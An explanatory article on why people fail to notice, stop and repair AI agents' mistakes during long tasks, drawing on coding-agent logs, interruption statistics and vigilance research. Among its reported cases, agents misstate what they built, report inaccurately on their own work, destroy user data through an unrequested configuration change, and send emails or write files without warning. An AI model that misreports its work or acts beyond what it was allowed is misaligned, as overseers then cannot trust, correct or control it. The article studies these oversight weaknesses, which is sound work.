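# Why People Fail to Take Back Control from AI Agents During a Task

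## What does taking back control from an AI agent involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out many steps towards a goal that a person has set. People now give agents tasks that run for minutes, hours or days without anyone directing each step. The person who delegates such a task is its overseer and has to step in if the work goes wrong. Psychologists and engineers studied this kind of job in cockpits and control rooms long before AI agents existed, and much of what they learned is about why people do it badly.

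Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed logs of 20,574 real sessions between software developers and coding agents. In one, a developer building a web page of trending memes asked, "could we paginate?" The developer apparently wanted numbered pages, or at least a next-page button. The agent built infinite scroll, where more items load as the reader moves down, and called it pagination. The developer then had to ask how to reach the next page.

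That misunderstanding came to light within one exchange. Suppose instead that it happens three minutes into an hour-long job, and that the agent goes on to write database queries, tests and documentation for infinite scroll. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has names for what follows: contamination, when later steps keep and reuse a faulty state, and cascade, when one error influences several later events. The tests would probably pass, since the agent wrote them for the feature it had built. To rescue the job, the overseer would have to do five things:

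1. Notice a sign of trouble, perhaps the word "scroll" in the agent's running log.
2. Judge that it matters, because this is a different feature and not another name for the right one.
3. Decide to intervene now instead of waiting to see the result.
4. Stop the agent before harm is done, for instance before it publishes the page.
5. Resume or repair the work, which means finding everything that rests on the misreading and putting it right.

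People can fail at any of these steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One participant, ordering pizza and side dishes, read in the agent's log that the cart held three items and believed it, so they failed to notice that it held only two. In another task, a participant noticed an error but thought it acceptable, and so went no further than the second step. Someone who gets past both steps may still let the agent continue, sometimes because of the effort already put into the task, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment.

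The fourth step depends on timing. Another developer in the logs of Tang and colleagues wanted help with passwordless login. The agent changed the configuration of the cloud service that held the user accounts, which destroyed existing user data. The developer noticed, understood and objected in strong language, but the data was already gone. The developer then learned from an error message that the agent's next changes would have deleted the accounts again, and this time told it to stop implementing and only plan a recovery. The developer had to do part of the repair by hand, reverting code and restoring the system's state.

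### The chance of getting through all five steps

Since each step matters only if the person has completed the ones before it, the chance of a successful rescue is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(judge | notice) × P(decide | notice, judge) × P(stop | notice, judge, decide) × P(repair | all four earlier steps)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the chance that an overseer who has noticed the sign also judges that it matters. The formula does not assume that the steps are independent. Noticing the sign late lowers the chance of stopping in time, and the fourth term includes that effect.

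In an invented example, an overseer has a 0.8 chance of succeeding at each of the five steps. The chance of succeeding at all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so even an overseer who seems competent at each step would fail to take back control about two times in three.

If the overseer instead notices only one fault in ten, and the other four steps keep their invented 0.8 chance of success, overall success falls to about 0.04. A perfect stop button, which raises the fourth term from 0.8 to 1, brings it to about 0.05. Even if all four later steps were perfect, overall success could not rise above 0.1, because a product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest term. Doubling the chance of noticing, from 0.1 to 0.2, would help more than the perfect button. Improving one step cannot make up for another that nearly always fails, so it helps to find the weakest step before building anything.

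Real data rarely let us separate the terms, but one experiment comes fairly close. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, a planted error that passed the visible checks. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. This figure covers only the other four steps, because the agent had already finished and there was nothing to stop and no harm to prevent. Participants seem to have failed at the early steps. In 34 of the 43 missed cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who had seen a serious fault and chosen to leave it would be unlikely to give such high ratings. Some participants ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, while others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

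The formula describes one fault and one attempt to intervene. An overseer who misses the first sign may catch a later one, but by then there is usually more to undo and less time to do it. The formula also ignores the downside of stopping an agent that was doing fine. An overseer who interrupted every minute would score well on the first four terms but get very little work out of the agent.

### Approval, interruption and takeover

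"Stepping in" covers three different acts, and they ask different things of a person.

Approval means allowing or refusing a single action when the agent asks permission. Magentic-UI, for instance, asks before taking a step it cannot reverse. The agent chooses when to ask and waits for the answer, so the overseer does not have to notice when to intervene or hurry to stop anything. The overseer still has to judge the action from whatever information the prompt supplies. Approval also does not cover actions for which the agent never asks permission. In the pagination case, the agent may never ask, because each edit looks harmless on its own.

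In an interruption, the overseer pauses or stops the agent while it is working. The overseer must get through the first three steps unprompted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that users must find and define a problem before they can take control to correct it.

Takeover goes further because the person stops the automation and does all or part of the task directly, for example by taking control of the live browser in Magentic-UI or by editing the code. It requires the most knowledge of the three and is one of two ways to complete the fifth step. The other is to give the agent better instructions and have it resume. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, 1,504 breakdowns reached a visible resolution. The agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91% of these, and the developer took over in under 6%. The true share of takeovers is likely higher, since developers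 can fix code themselves without leaving a trace in the chat log.

These differences also affect what an overseer needs. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, lists four conditions for effective oversight: access to the relevant knowledge, the causal power to change what happens, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A stop button gives an overseer causal power but not the knowledge of when to press it.

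### Supervisory control and the ironies of automation

Engineers call the overseer's job supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, trace the term to an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary. The supervisor cannot, and is not meant to, be aware of everything that happens in such a system.

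They describe the work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience. Intervening means interrupting the automatic control loop to switch tasks, deal with an emergency, or carry out repairs. The five steps of a rescue describe in more detail the part of this cycle where monitoring turns into intervention. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists diagnosing problems as a separate function between monitoring and intervening, which is roughly the second step of the rescue.

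In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers supervising coding agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw the process. Much of Sheridan's cycle still applied. The developers planned, monitored and corrected, and they distinguished between instructing the agent again and fixing the code themselves. They also drew a stage that Sheridan did not have, which the researchers call Wait. While the agent worked, the developer turned to another agent, other work or YouTube. Checking then shifted to a separate review at the end, so an early misreading could spread through the whole run before the developer reviewed the work.

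Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about process plants, gives the best-known argument about why such supervision goes wrong. Designers may regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. They automate what they know how to automate and leave operators the remaining tasks, which are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

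Both remaining tasks are harder than they look. Physical skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. The operator must also know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who must take over suddenly has only minimal information. When a takeover is needed, something is probably wrong with the process and calls for unusual actions, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload.

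People become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Monitoring also has a logical problem. If a computer controls the process because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

The last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely have to intervene and so get less practice than those who face frequent alarms. If this carries over to AI agents, each remaining intervention will become harder as agents improve. Agents do seem to be improving, since Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per developer message declined between February 2025 and April 2026. However, Bainbridge relied on other people's studies and ran no experiment for the paper.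 Bainbridge gives good reasons to expect skill and awareness to decay but doesn't estimate how much or how fast. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also a position paper, and describe the evidence for agents as still emerging.

### How AI agents differ from autopilots

Most of the older evidence comes from machines that hold a course, a temperature or a distance to the car in front. AI agents differ from these machines in ways that affect particular steps of the chain.

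AI agents differ from autopilots first in their goals. An autopilot has a target altitude that anyone can compare with the actual one. Mitchell and colleagues observe that long texts and programs often have no single correct answer to check against, and that agents produce intermediate steps faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Some users of Magentic-UI also changed their minds about what counted as a correct result while the agent was working. Agents can take a wider range of actions, too. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using the general-purpose agent OpenClaw, which wrote files or sent emails without warning. It compares their reactions with the surprise of pilots whose cockpit automation took correct but unexpected actions. But an autopilot works in a single domain, and its possible surprises are easier to anticipate.

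A misunderstood request is harder to detect than a physical fault such as an aircraft drifting off course. The drift shows on an instrument, but an agent that has misunderstood a request can still produce working code, passing tests and a confident summary. Tang and colleagues identified 16,118 breakdowns, counting only cases in which a developer objected. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of them and reported inaccurately on its own work in 23%. Older machines can hide faults too. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it until the trend is out of hand. But engineers can add an alarm for a known variable, and no instrument measures whether an agent's work matches what the user meant.

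Pilots and plant operators train for their work, whereas anyone with an account can start an AI agent. Langer and colleagues report that the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but places no oversight duty on private end-users. Using agents often may not make up for a lack of training. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with agents had no detectable relation to fixing silent defects, but skill in the underlying task did. Beginners in the programming language Python fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those two groups had only six and seven members.

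Finally, the overseer may be absent, unlike a pilot, who stays in the cockpit when the autopilot is on. Developers in the online discussions that Park and colleagues studied described agents running "for days without interruption". An absent person can't notice a fault until something calls them back, and they then have to reconstruct what happened. One Magentic-UI user said that after missing a point in the agent's run, "it's hard for me to go back."

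Bainbridge distinguishes processes that operators can shut down easily and with little loss from those that someone must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. Much agent work is of the first kind, which is an advantage for the overseer. A half-written program stays as it is when the agent pauses, and earlier versions of the files often survive. Of the breakdowns in the developer logs, 90.5% led only to wasted effort and lost trust, and just 11 caused system damage that was hard to reverse. In five of those 11, the damage was outside the project, in external systems such as the one that held the user accounts, where stopping the agent does not undo it.

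## How often do people step in while an AI agent is working?

In logs of coding agents, people interrupt roughly 5% to 9% of turns. A turn starts with the user's message and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The best-known figures come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Because Anthropic runs the product, it could follow whole sessions and time each turn. It used its own AI model, Claude, to classify what happened in the sessions.

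### What Anthropic measured

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds that stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled and, Anthropic suspects, people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. An interruption rate averaged over all turns therefore mostly describes jobs of a minute or so, and we can learn little from it about jobs that last an hour.

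At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic also had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Some users had received enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the code (7%), or had changed their requirements (5%). So a good share of interruptions are not attempts to rescue a task that has gone wrong.

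Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that its staff needed to intervene less often. That is plausible, but Anthropic used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded, so a task with a fault that neither the employee nor Claude detected would count as a success.

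### Usage data from later in 2026

These figures predate August 14, 2026, when an automated check of each action replaced approval prompts as the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's curves start with beginners who approve every action, and such beginners are probably no longer typical. Many users had already moved away from prompts before the change. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

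*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides newer figures from outside the company. It covers almost 18,000 sessions with various coding agents, collected from more than 700 public code repositories, from January to September 2026. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed fairly stable, including in the first weeks after the change of default. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

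In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to leave its planning mode, though that action makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions. These users had apparently seen the plan and wanted to change it before the agent touched any code, which is closer to refusing a proposal than to catching a mistake halfway through.

The sample is unusual in some ways. Developers had to opt in to publishing their logs, and about 16% of sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely are missing. People may well interrupt more in those sessions, so the data may understate how often they step in.

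### What people do while the agent works

A log shows that someone stopped the agent but not whether they were watching it. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed both. They asked 19 Microsoft developers to use the agent in Cursor, a code editor, on 33 open issues in projects the developers had already contributed to. The developers followed the agent's work live for 84% of their 269 prompts and stopped it early for 11%. They stopped 39% of responses with more than three actions, compared with 9% of those with three or fewer.

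The difference is large, but the three percentages are consistent only if the longer responses were rare, perhaps one in fifteen. The 39% would then be based on about twenty responses. The setting also encouraged people to watch the agent, because a researcher was on the call, sessions lasted about an hour, and most participants had never used such an agent before.

Even so, some participants saw a problem, judged that it mattered, and still let the agent continue. One thought it was going down the wrong path but said, "I am scared it will break something", and waited for it to finish. Another realised from the length of a test run that the tests were failing. Instead of stopping the agent to explain this, the developer worked on the issue by hand until the agent ran into the failures, which may have been a sensible choice.

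*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study outside programming, in which 20 people each completed 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. The researchers assigned half the tasks, and participants chose the other half. The tasks took less than two minutes on average. On assigned tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person took 1.6, compared with 6.1 and 0.9 on tasks the participants chose.

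Participants stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing or got stuck in a loop, and when they discovered a preference they had not stated. For instance, someone who had asked for toothpaste might think of the brand only after seeing what the agent was about to buy. Sometimes participants stepped in because the agent could not operate a drop-down menu or get past a captcha, even though it had the right goal. A few took over before anything had gone wrong because an earlier attempt at the same task had failed.

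Guo and colleagues then grouped the participants by how often they intervened, how much they did themselves, when they did it and whether they handed control back:

- Takeover users intervened rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves.
- Hands-on users intervened often, also fairly late, and alternated with the agent.
- Collaborative users intervened selectively and earlier, and consistently gave control back.
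- Hands-off users let the agent run. The data from this group contained no interventions at all.

The grouping method produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, here four from only 20 people, so the groups are better read as descriptions than as fixed types. It is also unclear whether the hands-off users had nothing to correct or missed the agent's mistakes.

### Do experienced users monitor more actively?

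Anthropic thinks experience changes how people oversee an agent. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Because interruptions rise along with auto-approval, the company sees this as "some form of active monitoring" rather than a loss of oversight. It also argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

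Interviews in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) partly support this. Ten of the 12 daily agent users said they often watched the agent to catch errors, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But 11 of the 12 also switched to other work while they waited, and participants mostly found the agent's log illegible. One said they missed the end of a run "all the time" despite watching for it. Another, who had no technical background, could not evaluate the agent's work and said, "I basically trust it." If these users are typical, experienced users monitor agents only intermittently and don't understand much of what they see.

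The rise from 5% to 9% could also have happened without people paying more attention. A beginner who dislikes an action can refuse it at the approval prompt. A user who no longer gets those prompts has to interrupt the agent instead, so people may not be stepping in more often overall.

Longer turns would have a similar effect, because they give people more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt led to about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If every user had a 1% chance of interrupting after each action, the chance of an interruption during a turn of *n* actions would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for five actions and 11% for 12. That would be enough to produce the whole increase with no change in vigilance.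 This shows only that the explanation is possible, because expertise at a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Heavy users may also have differed from other users from the start. The approval figures cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the report had averaged about five a day. People who disliked working with an agent had probably stopped using it or used it less.

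Anthropic's figures for other companies' software that uses its models are harder to interpret as evidence of active monitoring. In that software, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. As Anthropic points out, approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, but this also means that people are less involved in the tasks where errors are harder to foresee.

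These rates are also hard to interpret. Anthropic took a rise in interruptions among customers as a sign of attention, and a fall in interventions among its staff as a sign that they needed to intervene less. Both readings may be correct. But if a rise and a fall can each be a good sign, we can't learn much from either without knowing how often people needed to step in.

### The missing denominator

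An overseer's success at stopping an agent is better measured by a catch rate:

catch rate = (turns that needed stopping and were stopped) ÷ (all turns that needed stopping)

An interruption rate is the share of all turns that users interrupt, including unnecessary interruptions. Suppose a user interrupts 9 turns in 100, 3 of them because the agent has gone wrong. Anthropic's list of reasons for interrupting suggests that about a third are for this reason. If 4 turns needed stopping, the user caught 75% of them, but if 30 did, the user caught only 10%. The interruption rate is 9% in both cases, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

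Interruption counts miss the complaints users make after a turn has ended. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, ten times as often as they interrupted. An AI model labelled these complaints, and it agreed with human judges about 79% of the time on a test sample. Most of the complaints were not failures to interrupt, because when a turn takes 20 seconds, it is usually sensible to let it finish and then correct it.

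Complaints, including those Tang and colleagues counted, also leave out faults that nobody noticed. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of conversations with AI systems, has a separate category for these unnoticed faults and notes that the user may even thank the AI. Asking users would not help much either, since most people who missed a planted defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were confident in the code.

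Some evidence suggests that interruptions increase less than faults do. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner over the code that developers saved. The scanner flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines where the agent had written nearly all of the code, against 0.12 where people had written everything themselves. Yet interruption rates ranged only from 3.5% to 5.2% across the different ways of working. The comparison is rough, because a scanner can raise false alarms and many security flaws would be invisible to someone watching the agent type.

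It is also hard to say what "needed stopping" means, even with full knowledge of the fault. Some participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) overlooked an agent's first mistake because it carried on working and they expected it to correct itself later. Agents sometimes do. A simple rule is to interrupt when

(1 − *r*) × *L* > *c*

where *r* is the chance that the agent will fix the fault unaided, *L* is the loss if it does not, and *c* is the cost of interrupting. With invented numbers, an 80% chance of recovery, 30 minutes of wasted work and a two-minute interruption give an expected loss of six minutes, so stopping is worthwhile. If the agent would waste only one minute, it is better to wait. Two careful reviewers could still disagree about a particular turn, because they would estimate *r* and *L* differently.

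The same gap affects attempts to predict when people will step in. Guo and colleagues trained AI models on their participants' interventions, and the best one classified 85.3% of steps correctly. Interventions are so rare that always predicting "no intervention" gives the same accuracy, although the trained model did identify some of them. The training data also record what participants did, not what they should have done, so if a participant missed a fault, that step is labeled as one where the agent could safely continue.

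Researchers can plant faults themselves so that they know how many there were to catch. In one such test, Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers an approval prompt for one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. These tests measure how many people catch a particular problem, but not how often such problems arise in ordinary work. To estimate how often people catch problems in real long tasks, reviewers would have to go through a random sample of complete runs, including those that drew no complaint, and mark where stopping the agent would have been worthwhile.

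## Why does attention decline while people monitor automation?

Since the Second World War, psychologists have been planting rare signals and counting how many people notice. British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more blips the longer they watched their screens, even though they were extensively trained and had an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

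Mackworth reproduced the job in a laboratory. For two hours, observers watched a pointer that moved in regular steps, like a clock hand, and reported the occasional double jump. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of a US National Research Council report, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Later experiments with other tasks found that at least half of the eventual loss occurs within the first 15 minutes, and that the decline can begin within the first few minutes of very demanding tasks.

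The smooth curve describes groups. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) points out that individual results rarely follow it and that some experiments find no decrement. So an individual overseer can't use the half-hour figure to judge how long they can safely watch.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling observers how well they were doing could reduce or remove it. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call does little to rest the eyes, so tired eyes are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

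### Seeing less or reporting less

An observer who reports fewer signals may have become worse at recognising them or less willing to report them when unsure. The detection rate falls either way, so it cannot show which has happened, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate*. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms, which are reports of signals that were not there.

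In this theory, every event gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a signal. Signals give more evidence than non-signals on average, but the two ranges overlap. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the response criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

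Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The criterion lies −z(false-alarm rate) standard deviations above the average non-signal.

Suppose an observer catches 84% of signals at the start of a watch and 50% an hour later. The table shows three ways this could happen, using invented numbers.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
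| Start of the watch | 84% | 5% | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 50% | 5% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 50% | 0.4% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Later, not attending 40% of the time | 50% | 3% | 1.9 | 1.9 |

If sensitivity has fallen, the observer needs a clearer signal. Encouraging more reports would produce many more false alarms. To catch 84% of signals again at a d′ of 1.6, the observer would have to raise a false alarm on about 26% of non-signals. If the criterion has become stricter, the observer can still tell signals from non-signals as well as before. Returning to the old criterion would restore the old hit rate and the old false alarm rate of 5%. It therefore makes sense to change what the observer expects to see, or to make a false alarm less embarrassing.

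The last row describes someone whose eyesight and willingness to report have not changed, but who is asleep, looking elsewhere or daydreaming for 40% of the watch. This person makes fewer reports of both kinds, and a clearer display would not help while they aren't looking at it. A researcher who calculated d′ and the criterion from those totals would wrongly conclude that the observer had lost sensitivity and become more cautious. Klein and Feltmate trace this third possibility to a 1963 paper by Jerison and Pickett, who emphasised the observer's decision about whether to attend to the display.

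### Does sensitivity really fall?

Since researchers first applied signal detection theory to vigilance, they have disagreed about whether observers become less sensitive to signals during a watch or only more cautious about reporting them. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that only caution increased, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile such results in 1979. In one experiment, some people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than a standard they had to remember. Everyone became more cautious over 45 minutes, but sensitivity fell only among people who had to remember the standard and heard 30 sounds a minute instead of 15.

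A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from studies published between 1980 and 1992. Most showed some decline in sensitivity, including many that lacked Parasuraman's combination of speed and memory.

Observers in these experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can barely fall further. When caution reduces their hits, their calculated sensitivity therefore falls too, even if their ability to detect targets has not changed. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, the other words were all objects. For a second group, they included a few lures, which were animals without four legs and so more likely to cause false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when it was calculated from all the responses. It did not fall when it was calculated from only the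 four-legged animals and the lures, but the shift towards caution remained.

Thomson and colleagues concluded that there was little empirical evidence for a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think this conclusion goes too far because it ignores much of the older literature, but they accept that near-zero false alarm rates and periods of inattention can each make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't.

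A newer method varies the strength of the signal. An observer who has lost sensitivity should still catch very obvious signals, whereas one whose attention has lapsed will miss those too. The first study of this kind found lower sensitivity, more caution and more lapses. Later studies have mostly found only more caution and more lapses. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), an editorial introducing a collection of new papers, cites a 2026 study by McCarley and colleagues that again found no change in sensitivity. The evidence has shifted towards lapses and caution, at least for the fairly simple tasks these studies use, which means that people who miss a signal late in a session could often have recognised it.

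### Rival explanations

For a long time, the leading explanation was that attention draws on a limited mental resource, which monitoring uses up faster than the brain can restore it. If so, harder monitoring should produce a steeper decline, and it often does. The decline is steeper when non-signals arrive faster, signals are harder to see or people have slept too little. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy fell further when people also had to remember locations.

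Mackworth's telephone call is hard to explain with this theory, because a ringing telephone should not refill an empty store. Feedback should not refill it either, but Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) found in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* that telling people at intervals how they were doing reduced the decline, by an amount that depended on their cognitive ability. Some versions of the theory allow for a reserve of energy that the brain uses only when the task seems worth the effort. That would explain the telephone call, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since any recovery can be attributed to the reserve.

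Underload theories assume the opposite, that monitoring demands too little, so people become bored and carry on without much thought. In support, Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which people performed worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and others in which a more varied or engaging task improved performance. Both kinds of theory may be partly right, if too much demand and too little are both harmful. One experiment found a marked decline at low and high mental load and none in between, although researchers have not always been able to repeat that result.

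According to mind-wandering theories, attention shifts to the person's own thoughts. People report more unrelated thoughts as a watch continues, but that alone does not show that the thoughts cause missed signals, since loss of interest could produce both. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe two recent sets of experiments, by Drody and colleagues and by Schwartzman and colleagues, in which greater motivation and interest reduced the growth of mind-wandering and of attention to other media, as well as the fall in performance. These results fit the idea that people keep weighing the task against other things they could be doing. A simple loss of capacity explains them less well, although in other studies rewards helped only briefly.

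Another explanation is that signals are rarer than new observers tend to expect. As observers learn the true rate, they report less often, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals. Craig found support for this explanation in an analysis of 30 published studies. It accounts for observers' growing caution about reporting signals better than it accounts for their lapses in attention.

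This caution can be reasonable. Suppose that for the observer from the table, with a d′ of 2.6, missing a fault does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimizes the expected harm. If one event in 100 is a fault, an observer using that criterion catches about 76% of the faults. If only one in 1,000 is a fault, the best criterion is stricter, and the observer catches about 44%, despite being just as skilled and alert. The caution becomes a mistake when observers underestimate how common faults are or how much harm one would do.

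Hancock argues, more radically, that the decrement is largely a product of the experiments, in which psychologists impose a dull watch on people who did not choose it and have nothing at stake. Some evidence supports this. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, looked for the effect in real work, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that sensitivity did not fall with time when people read mammograms, where a miss can be very serious. More complicated displays sometimes help too. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and found little or no decrement, although the observers still missed signals throughout. But when Jerison asked people to watch three displays, performance fell from the first signal, so complexity does not reliably help.

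The wartime radar operators are evidence against Hancock's argument. The stakes for them were very high, and their attention declined on patrol before anyone had designed an experiment to study it. Dull displays and a lack of consequences seem more likely to worsen the decrement than to create it. Lupiáñez and colleagues, like Klein and Feltmate, now think no single theory will explain every case.

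### Drivers and drone operators

Monitoring an automated car resembles supervising an AI agent, because a machine does the work while a person watches for what it may miss. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee and colleagues had people monitor the road for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. The participants detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and responded more slowly to those they did detect. They also rated the job as demanding and stressful, and found it hard to stay engaged.

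That experiment can't show whether automation was responsible, since people may also notice less after 40 minutes of ordinary driving. A later experiment by Greenlee and colleagues compared partially automated driving with manual driving, and performance deteriorated over time only with automation, according to *Mind the road*, a more recent simulator study. *Mind the road* found a weaker pattern in its own experiment. Time had no overall effect on how fast people responded to hazards, but responses slowed slightly under automation and stayed about the same in manual driving.

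A simple depletion theory does not easily explain this comparison, because steering a car takes effort and should use up the resource faster. Perhaps steering also keeps drivers' attention on the road, whereas passengers have to keep it there by willpower. But all three experiments took place in simulators, where the researchers chose the task and nobody could get hurt, so they only partly answer Hancock's argument.

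Drone operators have an even quieter job. Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, asked 22 US soldiers to monitor a map in a drone simulator for two hours with four events a minute and another two hours with 19 a minute. They had to press one key when a symbol changed and another when a threat appeared. With four events a minute, accuracy fell from about 92% in the first 15 minutes to 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% from then on. With 19, it averaged about 91% and did not clearly decline.

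This appears to contradict the finding that faster events make the decrement worse. The results probably differ because the extra events in most laboratory tasks are non-signals that the observer ignores, whereas the soldiers had to respond, so more events gave them more to do. The result is also shaky, because the decline in the quiet condition only just reached statistical significance, and when the soldiers returned for a second session, accuracy declined in the busy condition as well.

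Neither experiment gave people much chance to do something else, but the one in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) did. Thirty people supervised a simulated network of unmanned vehicles for four hours, three to a room, with their phones, books and laptops. The mission required them to act for less than 2% of the time. Hart coded the video and found that participants gave the display their full attention for 34% of the session, watched it while doing something else, such as eating, for 22%, and did not look at it for the other 44%. One person slept for nearly half an hour. Full attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

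People who paid more attention tended to perform better, but the link was weak, and three of the eight best performers gave the display their full attention for less of the time than average. The person who came second spent two hours in a heated political debate but still looked back at the display about 42 times an hour. Another participant in the debate looked away from it just as often, but at a personal laptop instead of the mission, and was not among the top eight. The overall score covered finding and destroying targets, which depended on people acting promptly. Hart suggests that, for this kind of work, checking the display often may be nearly as effective as watching it continuously, though this is based on only a handful of people.

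### Watching an AI agent

Some features of an overseer's job should make the vigilance decrement worse. An agent can produce steps quickly, and the overseer has to compare each one with a remembered instruction. A similar combination of speed and memory lowered sensitivity in Parasuraman's experiment. The signal is also much less clear than the double jump of a pointer that Mackworth's observers knew to look for. A developer who asks for page numbers has no reason to look out for the word "scroll", so sensitivity may be low from the first minute, before any decline begins.

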